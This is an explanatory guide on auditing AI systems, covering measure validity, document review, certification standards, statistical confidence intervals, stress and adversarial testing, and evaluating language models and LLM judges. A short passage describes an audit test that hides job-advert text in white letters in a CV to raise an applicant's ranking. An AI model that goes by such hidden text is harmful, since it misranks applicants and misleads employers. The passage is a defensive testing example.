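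Repeating the calculation would not expose the problem, because it would give 1.0 every time. The measure is *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results, but it is not valid. NIST notes in its 2025 outline that evaluators who simplify a concept may measure it more reliably but learn less about the system, which reduces validity. For example, a score above the median is easier to define and count than a fair chance of being considered.

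An auditor can look for such failures by trying to describe a system that would score well and still breach the duty, like the X-ray tool that never flags anything. In the hiring case, an auditor could find the clue in the company's own risk assessment. Lam and colleagues therefore want the auditor who reviews that assessment to share details of the page layout with the auditor who reviews the statistics, so that the second auditor can question the choice of measure.

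A valid measure can also stop being valid once people aim for it. This is Goodhart's law, which the NIST draft warns about for benchmarks, according to Marks. If the hiring company knew that auditors compared scores with the median, it could adjust the scores of candidates near the middle of the ranking without changing the first page. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies could similarly work backwards from their published criteria, but don't expect this to be an immediate problem. Publishing the criteria makes the audit easier to understand but also easier to game, so auditors should use more than one measure. Marks reports that the NIST draft also recommends several complementary approaches.

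### Testing the wrong thing

An auditor who applies a valid measure to the wrong object will still get the wrong answer. Article 15 concerns the accuracy of AI *systems*, but developers often test only the model. Suppose the model in the X-ray tool gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and the tool sends an alert above 0.5. The provider reports that it detects 90% of collapsed lungs at that setting. To reduce false alarms, the hospital raises the cutoff to 0.8, and the detection rate falls to 70%. The model has not changed, and the provider's result is still correct at the original cutoff, but it no longer describes the system the doctors use.

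Buscemi and colleagues' calibration check has the same limitation because it tests only the model. Lam and colleagues address the problem more directly by requiring a company whose hiring tool has several automated components to show that it has defined the tool appropriately. The company must also list the settings that users can change, identify those that affect outcomes, and disclose the settings it used in its analysis. With the equivalent information about the X-ray tool, an auditor would know to ask the hospital about its cutoff.

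An auditor cannot assume that a good model and a good interface make a good system, even if each has been tested separately. NIST points out that the parts of an AI system often interact in ways that are hard to predict, and that people may use the system differently in practice than in the evaluation.

Scope errors can also involve time. Lam and colleagues require the data to come from within a year of the analysis. They also require the analysis to be less than a year old when the audit starts, or to follow any major update, unless the company can justify relying on an older one. Without these requirements, the auditor might approve a version that is no longer in use.

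### Who sets the threshold

The AI Act leaves the initial choice of accuracy level and metrics to the provider, which must declare them in the instructions for use. The provider knows the system best, but it has an interest in declaring a level that the system already reaches.

Legislators could set the number themselves, which would give it democratic authority and treat every provider alike, but no single number would suit both an X-ray tool and software that watches for cheating in exams. Lam and colleagues warn that systems pass too easily if a law is too broad, while a law that is too specific does not fit every system and can turn the audit into a checklist that misses the law's purpose.

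Standards bodies can write more specific requirements than legislators and revise them more often, and the EU is relying on harmonised standards to supply much of the detail missing from the law. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues that standardised tools and metrics make assessments consistent and more widely acceptable, and gives industry a significant role in developing them. Lam and colleagues worry that companies will use such a role to shape standards in their own interests. Experts still disagree about how to define fairness mathematically, so a standards committee may have to choose between values as well as techniques. NIST plans to leave specific technical requirements out of its proposed standard because the field is changing too quickly.

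Auditors are in principle more independent than providers, and may have seen many similar systems. But they compete for clients, and Lam and colleagues report that little prevents an auditor from making audits easy to pass, or a company from looking for the auditor most likely to approve its system. If auditors set the thresholds, the most lenient auditor could win the most business.

Where no suitable standard exists, the provider should probably set the threshold in writing before testing and give reasons for the auditor to judge. For the X-ray tool, the reasons should cover how long patients wait without it and how many false alarms the staff can handle. The auditor could then reject 85% as too low without having to choose another figure. Setting the threshold still requires a value judgement, but a regulator or a patient's lawyer can read the reasoning behind it.

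Some duties may never have an adequate measure. NIST acknowledges that some high-level objectives, especially heavily debated ones such as those about ethical behaviour, "may never be fully addressable by TEVV methods". A likely example is Buscemi and colleagues' check on whether a system's design aligns with fundamental rights. An auditor can establish that the provider consulted the people affected, changed the design in response and tested for discrimination. These findings are useful, but they do not establish that the system respects everyone's rights.

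NIST wants evaluation reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure. Financial auditors can do this formally by issuing a "disclaimer of opinion", in which they explain why they are withholding an opinion. According to Lam and colleagues, AI auditing has no widely adopted set of such outcomes. An auditor who has to choose between "pass" and "fail" may therefore present the result of a narrow test as a verdict on the whole duty.

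## Checking documents, records and the developer's processes

An auditor can check many criteria without running the system. Of the 66 checks that Buscemi and colleagues derived from the AI Act, 53 concern governance, documents and procedures. Most of the evidence for those 53 checks is in the developer's files and in what its staff remember.

Suppose the company behind the X-ray tool has released version 2.0. It has retrained the model on images from portable scanners. Alerts now go to the phone of the doctor on duty instead of a screen in an office. The hospital has installed the update and wants it audited.

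### Reading, interviewing and sampling

The auditor starts with the technical documentation, which describes the tool's purpose, design, data, tests and known limits. The auditor uses it to list claims to check. If the documentation states that two radiologists labelled every training image, the auditor asks how often they disagreed and who settled the disagreements, and requests the labelling records for some images. The auditor also looks for contradictions, such as a manual that recommends the tool for all patients when the dataset contains no children.

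The auditor should next interview managers and engineers separately, because managers tend to describe the procedure, while engineers can describe what happened last time. "What did you do when the detection rate last fell?" is a better question than "Do you monitor the detection rate?", because the auditor learns very little from a plain yes to the second. If the procedure requires two people to approve each release, and an engineer mentions that she released the latest fix alone, the auditor can look up the release record.

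The auditor reads only a sample of the records, so the size of the sample matters. Suppose a second engineer must review every change to the software, and the log lists 120 changes since the last audit, of which 12 had no review. An auditor who picks 5 changes at random has a 58% chance of missing all 12. With 20 changes, the chance falls to 10%. A sample with no missing reviews is therefore decent evidence that most changes were reviewed, but poor evidence that all of them were. The auditor, not the company, should choose the sample, and should add the changes where someone is most likely to have skipped a step, such as urgent fixes.

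### Tracing requirements to test results

The auditor then follows each requirement to the part of the design that is meant to satisfy it, the test of that part, and the result. For version 2.0, the trace might look like this:

| Requirement | Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at least 85% of collapsed lungs on images from fixed scanners | Retrained model, alert cutoff at 0.5 | 200 stored images of collapsed lungs | 180 flagged (90%) |
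| Flag at least 85% on images from portable scanners | Same model and cutoff | 200 stored images of collapsed lungs | 178 flagged (89%) |
| Send each alert within 60 seconds | Alert service | 500 images | Slowest alert took 41 seconds |
| Send each alert to the doctor on duty | Alert service looks up the staff rota | **None on file** | **None** |

The last row has no test result. The company built the phone alerts, but either nobody tested them or nobody kept the result. The auditor records a finding that the company has no evidence that the alerts work, though this does not show that they fail. The gap is serious for this hospital, where staff failed to open half of the earlier version's alerts in time. If the rota is out of date, the new alerts may go to a doctor who is off duty.

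An auditor can also trace from the software back to the requirements, and may find a function that no requirement mentions, such as an estimate of how far the lung has collapsed. The company may never have tested that function. But tracing won't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot. For example, the table for the original specification would have been complete, even though alerts would still have gone unread at night.

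Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, describe a longer chain that runs from a regulation to a claim of compliance, then to a risk or policy, a control, the evidence and the audit. If a control in such a chain fails, the particular claim that depends on it becomes invalid. They report that organisations rarely link operational evidence such as logs to their governance claims systematically, so an auditor will often have to build the chain.

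### Comparing the documented version with the deployed one

All of this evidence concerns the version described in the files, which may not be the one the hospital uses. The simplest check is to compare version numbers, but staff can forget to update them. A stronger check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the hash of the installed model matches the one in the test record, the installed and tested files are almost certainly identical. This is harder when the model runs on the provider's servers, because the auditor may have to rely on the provider's release records.

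*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from NIST, provides basic templates with seven fields for a dataset and eight for a model. Only the first field in each template is compulsory. It must contain enough information for a reader to tell whether a given dataset or model is the one described. A cryptographic signature is optional.

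Even when the models match, the systems may differ. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out the software that processes its output. In the X-ray tool, the alert cutoff is part of that software, so the model's hash stays the same when a hospital changes the cutoff. The auditor therefore needs the hospital's settings as well as the provider's files.

### What to look for in the files

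Data documentation should let the auditor judge whether the data suit the intended use. Amironesei and Dunietz's more detailed dataset template has entries for the data's source, how the developers selected and cleaned the data, who labelled them, how the labellers' agreement was assessed, and how the developers split the data for training and testing. For the X-ray tool, the auditor would look for the number of portable-scanner images and the hospitals they came from. The auditor would also check whether images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, which could make the test too easy.

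A change log should record what changed, when and why. The auditor compares its dates with the test dates. If the company last tested the model on 2 May and changed it on 10 May, the results apply to the older version. The auditor also asks about missing version numbers and vague entries such as "minor improvements".

Event logs record what the system did in use. An auditor can pick one X-ray and follow it from the scanner to the model's score, the alert and the doctor's response. The auditor can also compare totals. If the hospital's records show 3,000 chest X-rays in a month and the tool logged only 2,940, someone needs to explain what happened to the other 60.

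The risk file should list each known risk, the measure against it, the evidence that the measure works, the risk that remains and the person who accepted it. The auditor reads the file alongside the incident reports. If doctors have complained three times about alerts for the wrong patient and the problem is not in the risk file, the company is probably not updating the file. If an entry lists "staff training" as the measure, the auditor should check the training records.

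The NIST draft would make such files easier to compare, but it is a weak basis for an audit on its own. It is voluntary, and it covers datasets and models but not whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for systems less mature. Evaluation results are optional in its basic templates. The more detailed model template recommends a risk analysis but does not require one, and it does so only if someone has publicly documented harm from that model or a similar one. The templates are limited partly because they are for public documents, which Amironesei and Dunietz expect to be less complete than what a company gives its customers or regulators. An auditor should ask for the fuller internal version. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and planned a further revision, possibly the final one.

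### What a management-system certificate covers

A company can also have a certification body audit how it manages AI as a whole, usually against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). The companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), defines an AI management system as the connected elements of an organisation that establish its AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. These cover matters such as risk, data quality, security, ethics, and the verification and validation of algorithms.

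If the X-ray company holds a certificate, the hospital has some reason to believe that the company assigns responsibility for testing, reviews its risks and corrects the problems it finds. The hospital should check that the certificate's scope includes the team that makes the tool. But the certificate does not show that version 2.0 finds 85% of collapsed lungs. A company could test a tool before release, measure a detection rate of 64%, have the responsible manager accept the risk in writing, and still have followed its procedure.

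The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, missing a collapsed lung may gravely endanger a patient while posing little financial risk to a company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also warns that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A separate European standard, EN 18286, addresses that requirement, and companies can combine it with ISO/IEC 42001.

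ISO/IEC 42006 governs the certifiers themselves. It adds rules on AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it when they assess a certifier. The final draft, from early 2025, barred certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also could not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They could point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions.

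The draft also required certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent to cover damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and noted that this "is not product liability". Product certification is separate and follows another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although a product certifier can use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating checks.

### Kim and colleagues' prototype

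Few published methods examine both the organisation and the product, and fewer still come with evidence that they work. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a four-part prototype of such a method and tried it on two real systems. A research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, partly funded the work.

The first part is a *responsibility matrix*. Its rows are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. Its columns are the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. Each cell records how involved a group was at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank in their template because the right division of work varies between systems.

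The *interview protocol* gives the assessor questions for each group. The assessor asks everyone general questions, such as who should own the key decisions at a given stage and what they would change about the work. The assessor also asks leaders what would cause them to shut the system down, deployers how they would know when to return to an earlier version, and end users how they use the output to make a decision. The questions for affected communities do not require knowledge of any stage.

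With the *maturity matrix*, the assessor rates each of 41 subcategories from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), once for process and once for outcome. For monitoring, a team gets 1 for process if it has not thought about monitoring, and 4 if it has considered every critical aspect and plans regular interviews with users and affected people. To get 4 for outcome, it must be using the monitoring tools regularly and conducting those interviews. The assessor bases the process ratings on interviews and the outcome ratings on data, code, models and other records.

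The *report template* turns these 82 ratings into a rating for each stage:

| Stage rating | Meaning | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access | The assessor lacks the access to rate something |
| 2 | Below baseline expectations | At least one rating is "lagging" |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest rating is "basic" |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every rating is "intermediate" or higher |

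The whole system gets its lowest stage's rating, so a single "lagging" entry among the 82 limits it to 2 at most. This stops a company from offsetting a dangerous gap with good work elsewhere. But all subcategories have equal weight, so a team with no accessible record of its deployment decisions gets the same result as one with no plan for responding to harm. The scale also creates an odd incentive, because a company that expects a 2 could withhold a dataset and get a 1, which would reveal less about the system's faults.

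Kim and colleagues first applied the prototype to a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already retired. They interviewed four employees for one to two hours each. The firm had started the project because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for".

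The other system, still in testing at a large public agency, was meant to improve how the agency allocated housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end users, one of whom wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Staff had also changed on the tagging project. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, while the people who made the decisions are still there and problems are cheaper to fix.

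A test of either model's accuracy would probably have missed most of these useful findings. But they are evidence about the interviews more than about the whole prototype. The researchers collected no datasets, performance results or project documents in either trial, so they could not properly test the outcome half of the matrix. If they had applied their own rules strictly, they would have given both systems a 1 for inadequate access. They also used the interviews about the tagging tool to help design the matrix, then applied it to the same tool. Nobody from an affected community took part.

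Six practitioners then gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a large car company and one worked for a nonprofit. Most considered the prototype sound and expected experienced auditors to learn it easily. Three warned of errors, for example because assessors might judge the same evidence differently, and one of them thought errors in assessing a risky system could have severe consequences. Another practitioner found the framework too high-level. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment.

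Both lawyers also wanted assessors to work with the organisation over time and help it improve. This could be valuable, but a certifier under the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 could not recommend specific solutions to its client, because it would later have to judge them. An organisation that wants both certification and this kind of advice may need two firms.

Kim and colleagues found the six experts through their own contacts and further referrals, and none of the experts had used the prototype. The researchers describe the evidence as exploratory. They say a real test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations act on the recommendations and researchers compare those organisations' systems with other organisations' systems.

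### Whether document review rewards paperwork

One objection to reviewing documents is that it favours companies that are good at producing them. In Kim and colleagues' matrix, a team can score 4 for process documentation by recording every process at a stage, regardless of the quality of those processes. Other subcategories assess that quality, but the researchers still worry that organisations will use assurance for "performative compliance". They suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would help.

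Lupo and colleagues argue that audits are too slow for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software and can change or multiply between reviews. They compared 13 audit and assurance frameworks and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. Their alternative, which borrows from cybersecurity, converts evidence from logs and other tools into pass or fail results that continually update the status of each claim. So far, the only support for it is a benchmark they designed and a worked example with Microsoft 365 Copilot.

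Both objections are good reasons not to rely on documents alone, but more testing would not replace the documents. A test of version 2.0 in March measures only that version, so it cannot show whether anyone will notice if the detection rate falls after the hospital buys new scanners, or how long the company would take to restore the previous version. The best available evidence is how the company handled its last few updates and incidents, which an auditor has to learn from records and staff. Automated monitoring could show that the detection rate has fallen, but somebody still has to be responsible for acting on it.

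Auditors can also make paperwork harder to fake. Dated review comments, alarm logs and emails about a fault are better evidence than a policy written for the audit. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations document their work continuously, which leaves partial records from each stage that an auditor can compare with the finished file. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible, so documenting the work may also improve it.

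Records are still evidence only of what a company has done, so they don't guarantee that it will continue. If the X-ray company dismisses the two engineers who monitor the detection rate, its existing records will look just as good. The hospital would be wise to include a contract term requiring the company to report such changes.

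## Testing the system and reading the results

According to the company's files, version 2.0 of the X-ray tool flagged 178 of 200 collapsed lungs on images from portable scanners. The files contain no test of whether alerts reach the doctor on duty. The auditor has to run the tool to check the first result and test whether the alerts arrive.

### Repeating the developer's test

The auditor first repeats the company's test, using the same version of the tool, the same images, the same alert cutoff and the radiologists' original readings. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, uses the term "formal testing" only for tests that are run on a fixed, numbered version and whose results determine whether the system goes into use. An agency that buys a system may have to install it in its own environment before testing can start.

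The X-ray tool should give the same image the same score every time, so the auditor compares the results image by image. If the tool flags 178 images again but they aren't the same ones, something has changed, perhaps the software that resizes the images. If it flags only 165, the company may have tested a different version, used a different cutoff or left some images out of its count.

A matching result is good evidence that the company reported its test correctly, but not that the test was a good one, because the repeat has the same labelling errors and easy cases as the original. *Evaluate* also recommends more thorough retesting after small changes, which can affect an AI system much more than ordinary software. For example, if the company retrains the tool to find more collapsed lungs in children, the auditor should also repeat the tests on adults.

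### Designing a new test

Before seeing any results from an independent test, the auditor writes down which patients to include, how many, what cutoff to use, how to establish the right answer and what counts as a pass.

The images should come from hospitals that did not supply the company's data. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the tool's output, because it could influence them, and a third settles disagreements. The auditor also needs X-rays without a collapsed lung, to measure false alarms.

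Finding enough cases can be difficult. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the radiologists have to read about 20,000 images to find 200. The auditor could save work by searching old radiology reports for the diagnosis, but this would leave out the cases the original doctors missed. These are probably among the hardest, so the tool would look better than it is.

Suppose the auditor collects 200 new cases from portable scanners, each from a different patient, and the tool flags 176 of them, or 88%.

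### Keeping test data out of training

A test overstates performance if the model has already learned from the test cases, a problem called *leakage* or *contamination*. In a test on X-rays, for example, the training data may contain a test image, an edited copy of it or another X-ray of the same patient. Developers can also leak information without copying any data, by repeatedly adjusting a model until it does well on the test set.

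Cryptographic hashes reveal exact copies, but cropping an image changes its hash, so the auditor should also compare patient identifiers and search for images that look nearly the same. Testing on X-rays taken after the company finished collecting its training data is safer still. If the tool finds 97% of collapsed lungs in the company's test and 88% in a new one, leakage could explain the difference, but the new patients may be harder to diagnose.

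Another protection is to keep the test data secret. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a programme, still in its initial phase, in which organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them on the hidden data and publishes the results. The first three tasks concern quantum devices, human genome data and images of public safety events. None of these would help test the X-ray tool, but a group of hospitals could maintain a hidden set of chest X-rays in the same way.

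Keeping test data secret becomes less effective the more the data is used. An auditor who sends test images to a model on the provider's servers gives the provider a copy. Even if the images stay hidden, a company can tune its product to the test by submitting it repeatedly.

### What 176 out of 200 shows

The measured rate of 88% is above the required 85%, but another 200 patients would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

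Most textbooks give the following formula, in which p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the X-ray tool, this gives 83.5% to 92.5%. But the formula is less reliable than it looks. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the formula's intervals contain the true rate. With 100 cases, they do so 95.2% of the time if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. More cases don't always help. If the true rate is 0.5%, the intervals contain it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% with 592.

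*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found similar problems in simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets a perfect score, such as 20 out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

The *Wilson interval* is a better choice. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, along with Bayesian methods, and Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples of up to 40 and found it very similar to their preferred method for larger ones. It consists of every true rate r for which the measured rate would not be surprising, meaning that p is within z √(r(1 − r)/n) of r. Solving for r gives the two ends of the interval:

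[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.88 and n = 200, this is (0.8896 ± 0.0460) / 1.0192, or about 83% to 92%. The result is compatible with detection rates of both 84% and 90%, so the test does not show whether the system's detection rate reaches 85%.

If the auditor's pass rule requires the lower end of the interval to reach 85%, the tool fails. It would have needed to flag at least 180 of the 200, so the company's own result of 178 would also have failed.

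The auditor can work out in advance how many cases a test needs. For the lower end of the interval to reach a required rate r, the number is

n = z² r(1 − r) / (p − r)²

If the measured rate is 88% and the required rate is 85%, n is about 545. But a tool with a true rate of 88% will score below 88%, and so fail, about half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 1,050 cases. This calculation is called a *power analysis*.

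Subgroups are usually much harder to assess. Suppose 25 of the 200 patients have had lung surgery, and the tool flags 20 of them. The measured rate is 80%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The auditor can't conclude that the tool works well for these patients, or that it works worse for them than for others. The auditor should name the most important groups in advance rather than search through many subgroups for a bad result, because with 20 separate groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true rate.

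A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for leakage, mistakes by the radiologists, or testing at hospitals unlike those that will use the tool.

### When a test finds no failures

To test the phone alerts, the auditor triggers 300 of them at random times over several weeks, and all 300 reach the doctor on duty. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound of approximately

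3/n

For 300 alerts, the bound is 1%, so a hospital that sends 1,000 alerts a month could still lose ten of them. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 alerts without a failure.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients in drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 alerts went out at night, the bound for night shifts is 10%. When a trial has found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Here, the auditor should check that "delivered" in the phone log means the right doctor received the alert.

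### When cases are not independent

Both the Wilson interval and the 3/n rule assume that, once the overall rate is known, one result does not help predict another. If the auditor had sent all 300 alerts on one Tuesday afternoon, they would all have relied on the same entry in the staff rota, so the test would have been closer to one trial of the rota than to 300.

The same problem arises if the 200 X-rays come from 50 patients, with four images each. A tool that misses a collapsed lung on one image is likely to miss it on the next image of the same patient. A common approximation divides the number of images by

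1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 images are worth only about 80 independent ones, and the interval around 88% widens to about 79% to 93%.

Corrections like this can be unreliable in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues tested a standard one on simulated exams with several questions about each text, and its intervals missed the true accuracy too often. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping of questions by text worked at every sample size they tried. For the X-ray tool, using one image per patient is simpler.

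### Stress tests, adversarial tests and formal proofs

A random sample of ordinary cases may contain few of the situations in which a system fails. Auditors can look for those situations more directly in three ways, and passing a test means something different in each.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Difficult conditions, such as heavy load or poor images | Performance at each level of difficulty | The system coped with those conditions at those levels |
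| Adversarial test | Inputs that someone designs to cause a failure | Failures, and the effort needed to find them | This tester found no failure with these methods, time and access |
| Formal verification | A mathematical description of the system, a property and a range of inputs | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | The property holds for every input in the range, if the description is accurate |

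The auditor could stress test the X-ray tool by sending it 10, 100 and then 1,000 images at once, or by blurring the images step by step. Passing at 100 images does not establish that the tool would cope with 1,000. The most useful result is often the point at which performance starts to fall, because the hospital can compare it with its own busiest day or worst scanner.

**Adversarial tests** matter most where somebody has a reason to deceive the system, as job applicants do when software ranks them. An auditor might take an unqualified applicant's CV, add the text of the job advertisement in white letters that people can't see, and check whether the applicant moves up the ranking.

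A single successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but does not show how often real applicants will exploit it. Finding no weakness is harder to interpret. The 3/n rule does not apply, because 300 failed attacks are not a random sample of the attacks others may try. The auditor should report how long the testers worked and what access they had, since someone with more time or access may succeed.

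NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes red teaming as a stress test in which people also try to induce risks. It places red teaming between model testing, which confirms claimed capabilities, and field testing, which examines the effects of regular use.

**Formal verification.** Suppose the X-ray tool correctly flags a particular image. An engineer might try to prove that it would still do so if the brightness of every pixel changed by up to 1%. In symbols, if x is the image and f is the model's score, the property is

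f(x′) > 0.5 for every x′ within 1% of x

A proof covers every such variation, far more than anyone could test, but only for one X-ray. The hospital still would not know whether the tool finds the next patient's collapsed lung.

Proofs of this kind are generally not feasible for large models, partly because of the amount of computation they require. Many neural networks contain simple units that are either on or off for a given input. If 30 units could switch under the permitted changes, there can be more than a billion combinations to check, and each additional unit doubles the number. Engineers can avoid checking every combination by calculating the range of values that each layer might produce. But these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, until the final one includes both "alert" and "no alert" and the method gives no answer.

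The other reason is that nobody can express many of the properties people care about as formulas. An engineer can define a 1% change in brightness this way, but not "the image shows a collapsed lung" or "the software scored this applicant fairly".

Formal proofs are often more practical for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that the alert service always sends an alert to a doctor on the rota or to a backup number, whatever the model does.

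Some tests are too dangerous to run on the real system. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a similar but less critical system instead. Testers assess the risk, find a proxy, check that it resembles the original, write misuse cases and run them on the proxy. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner stands in for a self-driving car because both navigate and avoid obstacles.

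Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on measuring similarity, and the example shows how difficult this is. In it, the vacuum cleaner scores 9 out of 9 for risk to people, the same as the car. A proxy could help testers find faults in shared software, but the proxy's success would be very weak evidence that the car is safe around cyclists.

### What changes with language models

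Suppose a company rebuilds its hiring software around a large language model, which reads each application and decides whether the applicant meets the minimum requirements for the job. The statistics above still apply, but the same application can now get different answers on different runs, and it may be difficult to judge whether an answer is correct.

The main US guidance on such tests is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary set of practices that NIST published as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for structured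 tasks with verifiable answers. Checking whether an applicant holds a nursing licence is such a task, unlike judging whether she would make a good manager.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft with advice for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. One of the paper's main warnings is against adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

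That split can leave an auditor with an imprecise estimate of the model's accuracy. If only 50 of 200 questions remain for the final test and the model answers 44 correctly, the Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 94%. But an auditor checking a finished product has no reason to improve its prompts, and can use nearly all the questions for the final test.

#### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*, but the network notes that answers vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider processes requests in batches. Evaluators therefore need to run each question several times.

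They also have to decide how to combine the runs. Suppose the hiring model has an 80% chance of judging any application correctly, and each run is independent. Over five runs, its average accuracy is 80%. The chance that at least one of the five is correct is 99.97%, while the chance that all five are correct is only 33%. The 99.97% figure might suit a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but it would be very misleading for applicants, because the software reads each application only once.

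An average may also not show the pattern of failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models as agents, with five runs per task. It distinguishes an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Both may have the same accuracy, but a company can give the first agent's difficult tasks to a person, while it can't tell in advance which of the second agent's tasks need checking. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models may be more reliable, but the auditor should measure reliability separately from accuracy.

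More runs are not a substitute for more questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the agency's report AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, meaning performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. An auditor usually wants the second, because the company will use the software on new applications. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of its estimate is approximately

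(B + W/k) / n

where B is the variation between questions and W is the variation between runs of the same question.

Suppose B is 0.12 and W is 0.04. With 100 applications and one run of each, the standard error, a measure of the typical error due to chance, is 4 percentage points. Running each application ten times reduces it only to 3.5 points, but running 400 applications once each reduces it to 2 points, with 400 runs instead of 1,000. If the auditor wanted to know only how the model performs on the original 100 applications, ten runs of each would work well, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

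#### Sensitivity to prompts

Princeton's researchers found that agents often handled technical faults well, such as an unresponsive service, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. An auditor can test the hiring software for this problem by rewording applications without changing the facts. If an application passes with "managed a team of six" but fails with "had six people reporting to me", the software is responding to style.

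The auditor should treat the company's instructions to the model as part of the tested version, along with settings such as how much the model reasons before it answers. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do often search for better instructions. This is reasonable when they are looking for dangerous abilities, but it would give the wrong answer in an audit of a hiring product, because the product assesses applicants using the company's instructions.

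#### Automated graders

Reading thousands of free-text answers takes people a long time, so evaluators often have another language model, called a *judge*, grade them. Judges make systematic errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) mentions biases towards longer answers, confident answers and the judge's own answers.

Evaluators typically have people grade a small sample, report that the judge agrees with them, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces too many false positives, where systems appear to differ but do not. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a false finding that looked highly significant, even though the hypothetical researchers had taken several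 precautions.

A better approach is to use the human grades to correct the judge, with a method called *prediction-powered inference*. Its basic version is

corrected average = judge's average + average of (human grade − judge's grade)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 1,000 explanations that the hiring software gave for its decisions. Experts and the judge both grade another 100, chosen at random. The judge accepts 90 of these and the experts accept 84, because the judge accepts eight that the experts reject and rejects two that they accept. The corrected estimate is 90% minus 6 points, or 84%. An interval based on the judge's 1,000 grades alone would run from 88% to 92%, which excludes 84%. The corrected interval is about 78% to 90%, and it is wide mostly because experts graded only 100 explanations.

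Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics with fewer than 15 human grades. He advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its grades and human grades is below 0.2, and considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 or above.

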